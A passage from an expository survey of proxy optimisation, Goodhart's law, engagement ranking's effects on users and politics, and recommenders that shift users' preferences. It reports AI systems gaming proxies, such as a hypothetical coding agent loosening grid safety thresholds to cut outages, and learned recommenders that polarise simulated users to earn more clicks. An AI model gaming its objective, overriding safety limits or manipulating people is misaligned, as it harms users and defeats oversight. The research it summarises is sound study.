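Actual Balance also requires less agreement about measurement. People only have to rank states as better or worse to apply it, whereas compactness can depend on the numbers they attach to the ranking. Neither Neth's conditions nor the original one indicates how soon the harm will begin.

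Neth is sceptical about revising the proxy, because people use proxies when they can't measure everything they care about. Someone who knew the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need one. Neth finds it more realistic to optimise until things get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This isn't guaranteed to reach the best state, and someone still has to notice the decline, which may come late or have another cause. An A/B test wouldn't show a harm that both groups share equally, so an operator relying on the test would see no reason to stop.

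### Small weights and wrong weights

In the cases so far, the omitted attribute has had no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study an AI system that gives omitted qualities some weight because it has partly absorbed its designer's true goals. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated. They prove that it puts less effort than is ideal into the others. The same problem arises when teachers are paid by test scores, and the paper adapts the economic theory of that problem.

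Giving an external effect too little weight can still be much better than giving it none. Suppose the machine in the two-attribute example maximises √*x* + *w*√*y*, where the correct weight *w* is 1. With *w* = 0.5 it chooses *x* = 8 and *y* = 2, for a true utility of 4.24. With *w* = 0.1 it leaves only 0.1 units of *y*, for a utility of 3.46. The logarithmic case is more encouraging. A machine that maximises ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y* leaves 0.91 units of *y*, and true utility is 2.11, well above the 1.39 at the start. Even a tenth of the correct weight prevents the collapse, because the proxy also falls without limit as *y* approaches zero.

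A proxy of the wrong shape offers no such protection. If the machine maximises *x* + 0.5*y*, every unit is worth more as *x* than as *y*, so it converts all of *y* into *x*. Raising the weight on *y* changes nothing until it passes 1, and then the machine converts all of *x* into *y* instead. A feed's ranking score is also a sum with fixed weights. If the trade-offs between posts were this simple, a new term for harm to others might have no effect until its weight passed some threshold, and then dominate the ranking. Real trade-offs are probably less abrupt, but the example shows why including an effect in the objective isn't enough to protect it.

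Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. For every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, however bad that state is, some proxy that rewards every attribute will lead to it. Their example is a restaurant system whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but which sacrifices all satisfaction to serve more meals.

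In another of their examples, two trains approach a junction with four possible switch settings. A proxy can agree with human judgement on three of them and still rate the fourth, which causes a crash, as the best. A strong optimiser will then choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

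A small misplaced reward can also do great damage. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at a stepping stone or go on to the real goal, which brings a large reward followed by a long unrewarded stretch. If the proxy gives just a twentieth of that reward for each moment at the stepping stone, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever.

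### Limiting the optimiser

In all these examples, a weaker optimiser would have done less damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under their assumptions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. A random or incompetent agent is safe, because it takes skill to reach an extremely bad outcome. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them.

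The designer has to provide so much information because they don't know in advance which good outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the designer has to describe roughly a million. This calculation assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people generalise, so anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that another would be too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

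They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Even when the designer can convey very little information, there is generally some proxy that improves on the starting point if optimised to a limited extent. Developers can limit optimisation by stopping training early or keeping a system close to an earlier version of itself. Cross and colleagues recommend *quantilizers*, systems that choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the top one. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a disaster and the proxy ranks it first. A maximiser always picks it, while a quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth picks it 1% of the time.

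### Goodhart's law

These failures are examples of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

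In *regressional* Goodhart, anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads to unusual states where the old relationship between the score and the true goal no longer holds. The two-attribute example is a case of this, because *x* and true utility rise together only until the spare resources run out.

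*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that long answers may score well because informative answers tend to be long, in which case lengthening an answer won't improve it. In *adversarial* Goodhart, others exploit the measure for their own ends. *CHASE* (2026) studies a case in which outside agents rewrite content to suit a fixed ranking system.

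Choosing by an inaccurate score can still be worthwhile. Suppose the score is the true goal plus an error, and both follow independent bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of a very high score then comes from the true goal, so choosing higher scores keeps improving the result. *Heavy-tailed* errors, which are occasionally enormous, are dangerous because the highest scores then mostly reflect huge errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selection can become harmful if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a milder case in which further optimisation is useless rather than harmful.

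Whether the errors in the score depend on the goal also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting for ever higher scores drives the average value of the goal towards its minimum. Clickbait may have this structure, since its headlines get extra clicks because they mislead.

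### Which conditions hold for clicks

A feed has limited resources, since a slot that shows the rumour cannot show the recipe and readers have only so much time. The proof that omitted attributes run out applies to clicks even though they have little value in themselves. As Neth points out, it only requires the proxy to rise with whatever it measures, so it also covers proxies that are merely correlated with what people want.

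The doubtful assumption is that making any omitted attribute worse always frees up something that can raise the proxy. A fourth post might be clicked by only 2% of readers but do 5 cents of harm per click. In 1,000 showings it would get 20 clicks and do 100 cents of harm to other people, compared with 60 cents for the rumour. A feed ranked by clicks would still show the rumour, because it gets more clicks. Ranking by clicks doesn't take harm into account, so it leads to whatever amount of harm the most clickable posts happen to do, which may be far from the worst possible.

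Optimisation may benefit some attributes that the objective omits. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, cites evidence that diversity is associated with long-term engagement and retention. An operator that wants to keep its subscribers may therefore preserve some diversity even if it doesn't value diversity itself. The study makes no precise claims about how recommendations affect viewers' welfare, because the same behaviour could have several explanations.

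Floors probably protect readers better than outsiders, because a dissatisfied reader can close the app. Minimal Balance seems very plausible for a feed, since the best feed would surely preserve some accuracy and some consideration for outsiders. Actual Balance is also plausible if the comparison is with a chronological feed, because a feed with no accuracy would almost certainly be worse. But a click-ranked feed may never lose all its accuracy, because some accurate posts are popular. The theory gives good reason to expect damage where an omitted effect conflicts with clicks, but only field evidence can show how much damage real feeds do.

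Operators also revise their proxies, as X does when it changes the weights in its ranking score. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, but that remedy's guarantee depends on the operator knowing which attributes have become most valuable, and an operator's logs contain little information about losses to outsiders.

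## What engagement ranking does to users and public debate

An operator that cared only about its users could still harm them by ranking for engagement, because people often do things they later wish they hadn't. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such an operator to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad. A feed's operator has the same problem, because its logs record what users consumed but not whether they wanted more of it.

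### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees one item after another. With probability *p*, which they call the content's *moreishness*, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next item without thinking about leaving. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. The time spent on one item would be worth *W* elsewhere.

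A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is still interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Afterwards the user would like to leave but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps reaching for the next item. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W*. In total:

items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

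value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the value would be negative. The operator can observe the number of items but not the value. The table shows invented cases with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
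| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.80 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| More lasting interest instead | 0.889 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of nine items, but one gives the user a value of 1 and the other a value of 9. An operator that looked only at session length would think them equally good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a value of zero. Past that level the user quits "cold turkey", so as moreishness rises, the operator sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

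Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. The user is then best off at a *p* of about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items and a value of 6.5. Sessions are longest at a *p* of about 0.9, with 14.5 items and no value. An operator that starts at a *p* of zero and keeps raising it as long as engagement grows will help its users at first, but will eventually wipe out all their gains.

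In this model, nobody ends up worse off on average than if the app didn't exist, because the reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. Real people may predict badly, or may feel unable to leave, like the students who kept using TikTok for fear of missing out.

### How far ahead a user has to plan

Users can skip items they don't want in the hope that the feed will show them fewer like those. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long.

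In one of Shirali's examples, a person using a music service wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the listener at each step and the singer's songs are worth 8, but the songs hold the listener's attention twice as long. A service that maximises listening time will play the singer. If the listener refuses, they get nothing at that step, but the service learns what kind of listener they are and plays calm music from then on.

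Let γ be how much the listener cares about each step compared with the one before it. Accepting the singer for ever is worth 8/(1 − γ), and refusing once is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8, which corresponds to planning at least 1/(1 − γ) = 5 steps ahead. In general the listener has to look ahead by more than

*r*(wanted) / (*r*(wanted) − *r*(tempting))

steps, where *r* is the reward from each kind of item. If the singer were worth 9 instead of 8, the answer would be ten steps. It therefore takes more patience to escape a mildly disappointing feed than a terrible one, because there is less to gain from escaping. A listener who plans less far ahead gets the singer every time, and the logs show a satisfied customer.

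The burden of training the service falls on people with unusual tastes. If enough other listeners want calm music and refuse the singer, the service starts with calm music and nobody has to train it.

A button that signals disinterest makes a feed easier to steer, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. In the music example, a button that lowers the listener's utility by 0.5 when pressed reduces the required planning from 5 steps to 3.25, because the listener can press it and still enjoy some of the singer's songs. X's "not interested" option, which has a large negative weight, is such a button. Shirali assumes that users know what they enjoy and that the software already knows how each type of user behaves, so real feeds are probably harder to steer than the model suggests.

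### The audit of Twitter's feed

Researchers have to ask people whether a real feed shows them things they don't want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

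The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers vary. A rise of 0.2 SD would move an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| What participants reported | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
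| Their own view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones | −0.18 |

The feed also made readers slightly happier (0.12 SD), but it raised their anger by more than twice as much. Users liked its tweets a little better overall but liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen without it, even though Twitter's own tests show that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed. The pattern was similar when Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judge the tweets.

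This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking harmed users in early 2023 by showing them angrier and more hostile political tweets than they had asked for. However, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they read every tweet when they would normally have scrolled past some. The audit also measured people's feelings immediately after they read a tweet, and those feelings may not last.

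Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by *stated preference*, meaning what users say they want. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten best of the roughly twenty tweets they had collected. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and the feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on users' opinions of the two sides.

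People evidently mind insults aimed at others much less than insults aimed at themselves. Asking drivers about the shortcut in the three-post example failed for the same reason. But when two tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues chose the less hostile one instead of choosing at random, and this greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with more posts from the reader's own side. There must have been many ties, since only three scores were possible. A real platform would also have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, perhaps including civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome.

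### Why toxic posts do well

A browser-extension experiment that hid toxic posts from 742 people helps explain why an engagement ranking would favour hostile material. The extension hid any text that a classifier predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic. This removed 7% of posts, comments and replies, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that time on Facebook fell by 9%. People saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter.

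The toxicity of what people wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts. Toxicity is therefore partly contagious, so a platform that shows someone an abusive post also affects that person's readers. This is one of the few effects on third parties that researchers have measured in the field.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues studied why toxic posts hold attention. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, an increase of 18% relative to the average. Participants earned nothing extra for clicking, and the researchers attribute the clicks to curiosity. They also asked participants how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts in future. There were signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than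 a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked it. There was no such difference for a post with swearing, which people found more entertaining than a milder version.

The two experiments show that toxic posts attract engagement, though neither changed a ranking formula. Software that predicts engagement well will therefore tend to rank toxic posts higher unless something else in the formula lowers their rank.

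Low-quality news has a similar but much smaller advantage. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed almost 11 million posts with news links on seven platforms, mostly from January 2024. To avoid comparing popular accounts with obscure ones, they compared each post only with others by the same user. Links to the least reliable sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the most reliable ones.

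Ranking can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was especially strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Mosleh and colleagues suspect that people prefer material that is novel, negative or moralising. Much of the gap came from well-known newspapers such as the *New York Times* doing worse than expected. Reliable news still received far more engagement in total because people posted so much more of it. On X, the only platform with data on views, unreliable links had a much smaller advantage in views than in likes and reshares. X's ranking may even have limited their reach, though the structure of follower networks could also explain the difference. The study is observational, so the posts may have differed in other ways. It doesn't support the common claim that engagement ranking drowns out reliable news.

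### Switching the ranking off

If engagement ranking makes people angrier at the other political side, turning it off should make them less angry. Meta and a group of outside academics tested this during the 2020 US presidential election, in some of the largest experiments ever run on a social network. They measured *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. People usually rate this warmth in surveys on a scale from 0 to 100.

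*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users given a chronological feed with users who kept the usual ranking. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, which is consistent with the browser experiment, but more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. After three months, their affective polarization had not changed significantly.

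Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to Scimex, this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Polarization again did not change significantly, and people knew less about the news. Untrustworthy sources had made up only 2.6% of the average feed, so the experiment removed less than one such post in a hundred, which was probably too few to change people's politics.

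In a third experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). This did not measurably reduce polarization either. The three results are strong evidence that a few months with a different feed would not make the average user less hostile to the other side. They also suggest that echo chambers, at least on Facebook, affect people's attitudes less than many critics had supposed.

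### Switching it on

All three Meta experiments changed the feeds of people who had already been using ranked ones, perhaps for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning ranking off and turning it on. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the experiment switched some of them to the ranked one.

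Turning the ranking on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD on an index of all the policy and news questions. Users who switched to it were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither change altered affective polarization or which party people identified with.

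Gauthier and colleagues think that the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed, and its posts had almost five times as many likes. People who had just switched to it began following more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the ranking off will keep seeing the accounts that it introduced. An experiment that only turns it off can therefore find no effect even if the ranking initially had a large one.

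Another possible explanation is that the people who started on the chronological feed differed from those who started on the ranked feed. They had chosen the chronological feed, since the ranked one is the default on X, and they were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who seek out the chronological setting may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't record. This group had only about 1,200 people, so repeating the study with more of them would be valuable.

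The experiment shows that a ranking can change people's political opinions without their asking for it, and that turning the ranking off doesn't necessarily undo the change. The move to the right isn't in itself a harm, and a move to the left wouldn't be either. The experiment can't show whether the change came from maximising engagement or from other choices by X, because the researchers compared whole feeds, not individual parts of the formula.

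### What these experiments could miss

The experiments on polarization were short compared with the trend they were meant to explain. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year on the 100-point scale over the past few decades (Stray, Baker and colleagues, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). If feeds caused this entire rise and switching to a chronological feed stopped it at once, the people who switched would differ from everyone else by 0.15 degrees after three months. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.4 degrees, even with 10,000 people in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce this noise, though probably not by enough. An experiment of that size could rule out a quick, large effect but would easily miss a slow one that mattered a great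 deal after twenty years.

They also changed the feeds of individuals, so, like an ordinary A/B test, they can miss the ranking's effect on what people post. If the ranking rewards nastier posts and politicians and journalists respond by writing them, those posts appear in both feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that their audit has this weakness too. Their chronological feed contained tweets by people who had spent years competing for engagement, and the participants had found some of those people through the ranked feed. The true effect on what people see may therefore be larger than the audit's estimate.

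The most serious charge against engagement ranking is that, over many years, it has made public debate more hostile for everybody. This is plausible but unproven. Evidence that toxic language is contagious and that ranking changes whom people follow gives it some support, but nobody has compared whole communities with engagement ranking to similar ones without it for long enough to see the effect on their politics.

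Stray, Baker and colleagues reduced polarization by about 1.5 degrees with feeds they had designed to do so. The Meta experiments tested only fairly simple changes, and turning off engagement ranking is a different intervention from replacing it with something better.

### Mental health

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts made users' mental health worse. For six weeks, they hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of 664 desktop users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD among the people with the filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. The deterioration persisted six weeks after the main survey.

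Symptoms did not change in a comparison group whose feeds lost the same amount of material at random, so a thinner feed can't explain the result. The filter also increased loneliness by 0.34 SD. It did the most harm to people whose feeds were full of posts from ordinary acquaintances, and hardly any to those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. This is probably because many toxic posts come from friends or political allies, and users who can't see those posts lose touch with what their friends and allies are arguing about.

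This is a single study of a few hundred people. The larger experiment with redesigned feeds, in which one version pushed toxic posts down the ranking, found no overall effect on well-being across its versions. Still, the smaller study's result is a reason not to assume that whatever harms the public also harms the user. A filter that makes people write less abuse benefits everyone who reads their posts, but the person using the filter may have less company as a result. The paper suggests labeling toxic posts with a warning instead of hiding them, and treating posts by acquaintances more leniently than those by influencers and institutions.

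None of these experiments studied adolescents, who are at the centre of the public argument about social media and mental health. In that argument, people often confuse the effects of young people's access to social media with the effects of how their feeds are ranked. Most of the relevant experiments tested access, with mostly adult participants. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues cite two in which people gave up Facebook before an election. Subjective well-being improved by 0.09 SD in one, and an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by about 0.06 SD in the other.

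The evidence they cite on the closest age group comes from Facebook's spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006, which worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Because Facebook reached a whole college at a time, this estimate includes the effects students had on one another, which an experiment on individuals would miss.

People disagree about whether effects of this size are alarming. If 10% of students have symptoms serious enough to need help, and everyone's symptoms get worse by 0.085 SD, that share rises to about 11.6%, assuming symptoms follow a bell curve. The average student would not notice the change, but in a country with ten million students, about 160,000 more would need help. The same average could also result from a large harm to a few students and none to the rest, in which case limits for everyone would be a poor remedy.

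The college evidence is of little use for judging ranking, because Facebook introduced its News Feed only in September 2006, when most of that expansion was over. Ranking itself could plausibly harm adolescents, who may find it harder than adults to stop once they are scrolling on impulse. To demonstrate this, researchers would have to leave teenagers on the platform with their friends and change only the order of the posts. Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment close to this with adults on X, although X's ranked feed also adds posts from accounts that people don't follow. They found no significant effect on well-being.

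## Systems that score higher by changing or flattering their users

In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, some people who moved to the ranked feed changed their political opinions and began following different accounts. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the system shows. Many such changes are welcome, including those that people pay teachers to bring about. But a preference shift can also raise a system's score. A recommender rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding posts that suit its users or by changing what users want so that they are easier to satisfy, and it earns the same reward for both kinds of click.

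### Why planning ahead rewards influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a small example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a recommender can either show him one, which makes him a believer by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or brings him back to his old self. The old Bob rates a conspiracy video at −100, and Bob the believer rates it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to the old Bob. If the system scores each video by how Bob feels at the time, showing him conspiracies for *n* steps in a row earns

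−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2)

Converting Bob at once and keeping him converted loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two and earns 800 over ten. A system that adds up rewards over three or more steps therefore does best by converting him, even though Bob would have been appalled by this before the conversion.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, because the initial loss of reward occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

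Engineers increasingly train recommenders by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. These recommenders have the same incentive, because each click depends on what the user is like at that moment. In a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), a program had already learned such a strategy. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a 75% chance.

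After training, the program spent roughly the first quarter of a session working out the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. Then it went back to left-wing articles and got more clicks. It polarised right-wing users too, but not the centrist user.

Losing some clicks early can easily raise the total. If eight right-wing articles are enough to bring a strongly left-wing user up to 75%, the system loses about 2.4 clicks (8 × 0.3) by showing them, then gains about 5.3 extra clicks (15 × 0.35) from the next 15 left-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the simulation is not evidence that real feeds polarise people. It does show that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect without being told to.

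### Why a short-sighted system can still shift its users

Rewarding a system only for the next click rules out strategies that take several steps to raise its score, including the one that Kasirzadeh and Evans observed, but it still allows influence that raises the score immediately, and it hides the later harm from that influence. Suppose a clickbait headline scores 12 points and a good article scores 10, but a reader who has fallen for clickbait trusts the feed less, so the next item scores only 5. A system that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait, while one that looks two steps ahead picks the good article, because 10 + 10 is more than 12 + 5. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but they conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

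It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces a simple test in which an agent either cooperates or defects in each round. If it cooperates, it loses half a point in that round and gains a full point in the next. An agent that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and agents trained in the ordinary way hardly ever did.

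Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop like those engineers use to tune learning systems. It trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common when the groups of agents were large. Each agent still learned only from the current round, but the outer loop favoured agents that were doing well at the time of the comparison, and those were often the ones whose earlier cooperation was now raising their rewards. Another standard method failed the test without any outer loop. In three runs out of five it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time, because an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation and high rewards tend to occur together.

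They repeated the comparison in a toy news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them and left if they didn't like it. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner and also changed users' interests faster and further. Moving agents between separate copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier actions, nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

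Companies run a process much like this outer loop by hand. Engineers may train every version of a feed on immediate clicks, but if the company tests the versions for a month and keeps the one with the best retention, it selects for anything that brings users back, including changes in the users themselves.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for an operator to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before deploying it, and to penalise the recommender for that change.

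In the model, a user's preferences at time *t* are a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and each item is a list of the same length, *x*. The item's value to the user is the sum of the products of matching entries. For someone whose interest is 0.1 in politics and 0.8 in cooking, a pure cooking video has a value of 0.8 and a pure political one has a value of 0.1. At each step, the recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one, with higher-value items more likely to be picked.

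The user's preferences then change. In the simulation, users drift towards preferences that are convenient given what they expect the feed to offer, such as liking politics when they expect a lot of it. They also give some weight to what they like now.

A real operator cannot see *u*ₜ and doesn't know how it changes. It has only a record of what it showed users and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from such a record. An assumed rule for how users choose turns the estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the data. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the operator repeatedly has it propose a selection, uses the network to simulate the user's choice, and adds both to the record. Many such simulations together predict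 the preferences a whole population would end up with. With 7,500 records of ten steps each, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules.

To decide which shifts are bad, Carroll and colleagues name *safe shifts*, which they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as a warning. They don't try to define a good shift. One safe shift is no shift at all, which means judging everything by the user's initial preferences. The other is the *natural* shift, which is how a user's preferences would have changed under a recommender that chose at random.

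The distance between the actual shift and a safe one is a difference in value, added up over all steps:

distance = Σ (value of the chosen item under the user's actual preferences − its value under the safe ones)

Suppose a feed has turned the cook into a political enthusiast. A political video now has a value of 0.9 to the cook but would have had a value of 0.1 under the cook's initial preferences, so it adds 0.8 to the distance from those preferences. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of each item's value to the user at the time, its value under the initial preferences and its value under the natural preferences. An item that appeals only to the changed user scores badly under the initial and natural preferences.

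The table shows the totals in the simulation. The far-sighted recommenders maximised their score over the whole session, and the short-sighted ones maximised it one step at a time.

| Recommender | Judged by preferences at the time | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
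| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An operator that saw only the first column would choose the far-sighted recommender without a penalty, because it produced the most engagement. Judged by users' initial preferences, though, the content it showed them had slightly negative value. With the penalty, the value by that same measure was 6.21. The short-sighted recommender without a penalty also moved users away from their initial preferences, but less.

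Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, and it is only about 8% compared with the unpenalised short-sighted system. But an operator that would otherwise run the far-sighted system would lose 30%, which few companies would consider slight.

In practice an operator would have to train the recommender on simulated users too, because letting it experiment on real ones could do the harm it is meant to avoid. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on their learned model of users, the penalty still worked, with values of 5.48 under users' preferences at the time and 5.61 under their initial preferences. But the learned model overestimated the sum of the unpenalised recommender's three values, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An operator relying on it would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how bad the worse one was.

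All these users are invented. Carroll and colleagues gave them similar starting preferences and made people's choices more predictable in certain regions of preference space, so that the system would score higher by driving users there. They acknowledge choosing a setting in which the system would act on this incentive. The result is good evidence that the penalty can work where the problem exists, but it doesn't show how often real recommenders have the problem. The penalty also protects only the user. If someone already likes rumours about their neighbours when they join, the penalty does nothing to change that preference or help the neighbours.

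### The search for a neutral reference point

Both of the safe shifts are open to objection. If the system judges everything by initial preferences, a person who joined a video app at 14 will have a feed that answers to a 14-year-old's taste. Natural shifts allow people to grow up, but they are natural only in name. In the simulation the random recommender moved people as well, in the opposite direction from the engagement-maximising ones. A random feed also depends on what is in the catalogue. If creators have spent years making videos to suit an engagement ranking, a random draw from those videos still carries that ranking's influence. And what would have happened without the system may be bad. A person left alone may drift into gambling, and a recommender that led them away from it would count as interfering. (Penalties on an agent's wider side effects run into the same difficulty, since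 they need a reference state of the world.)

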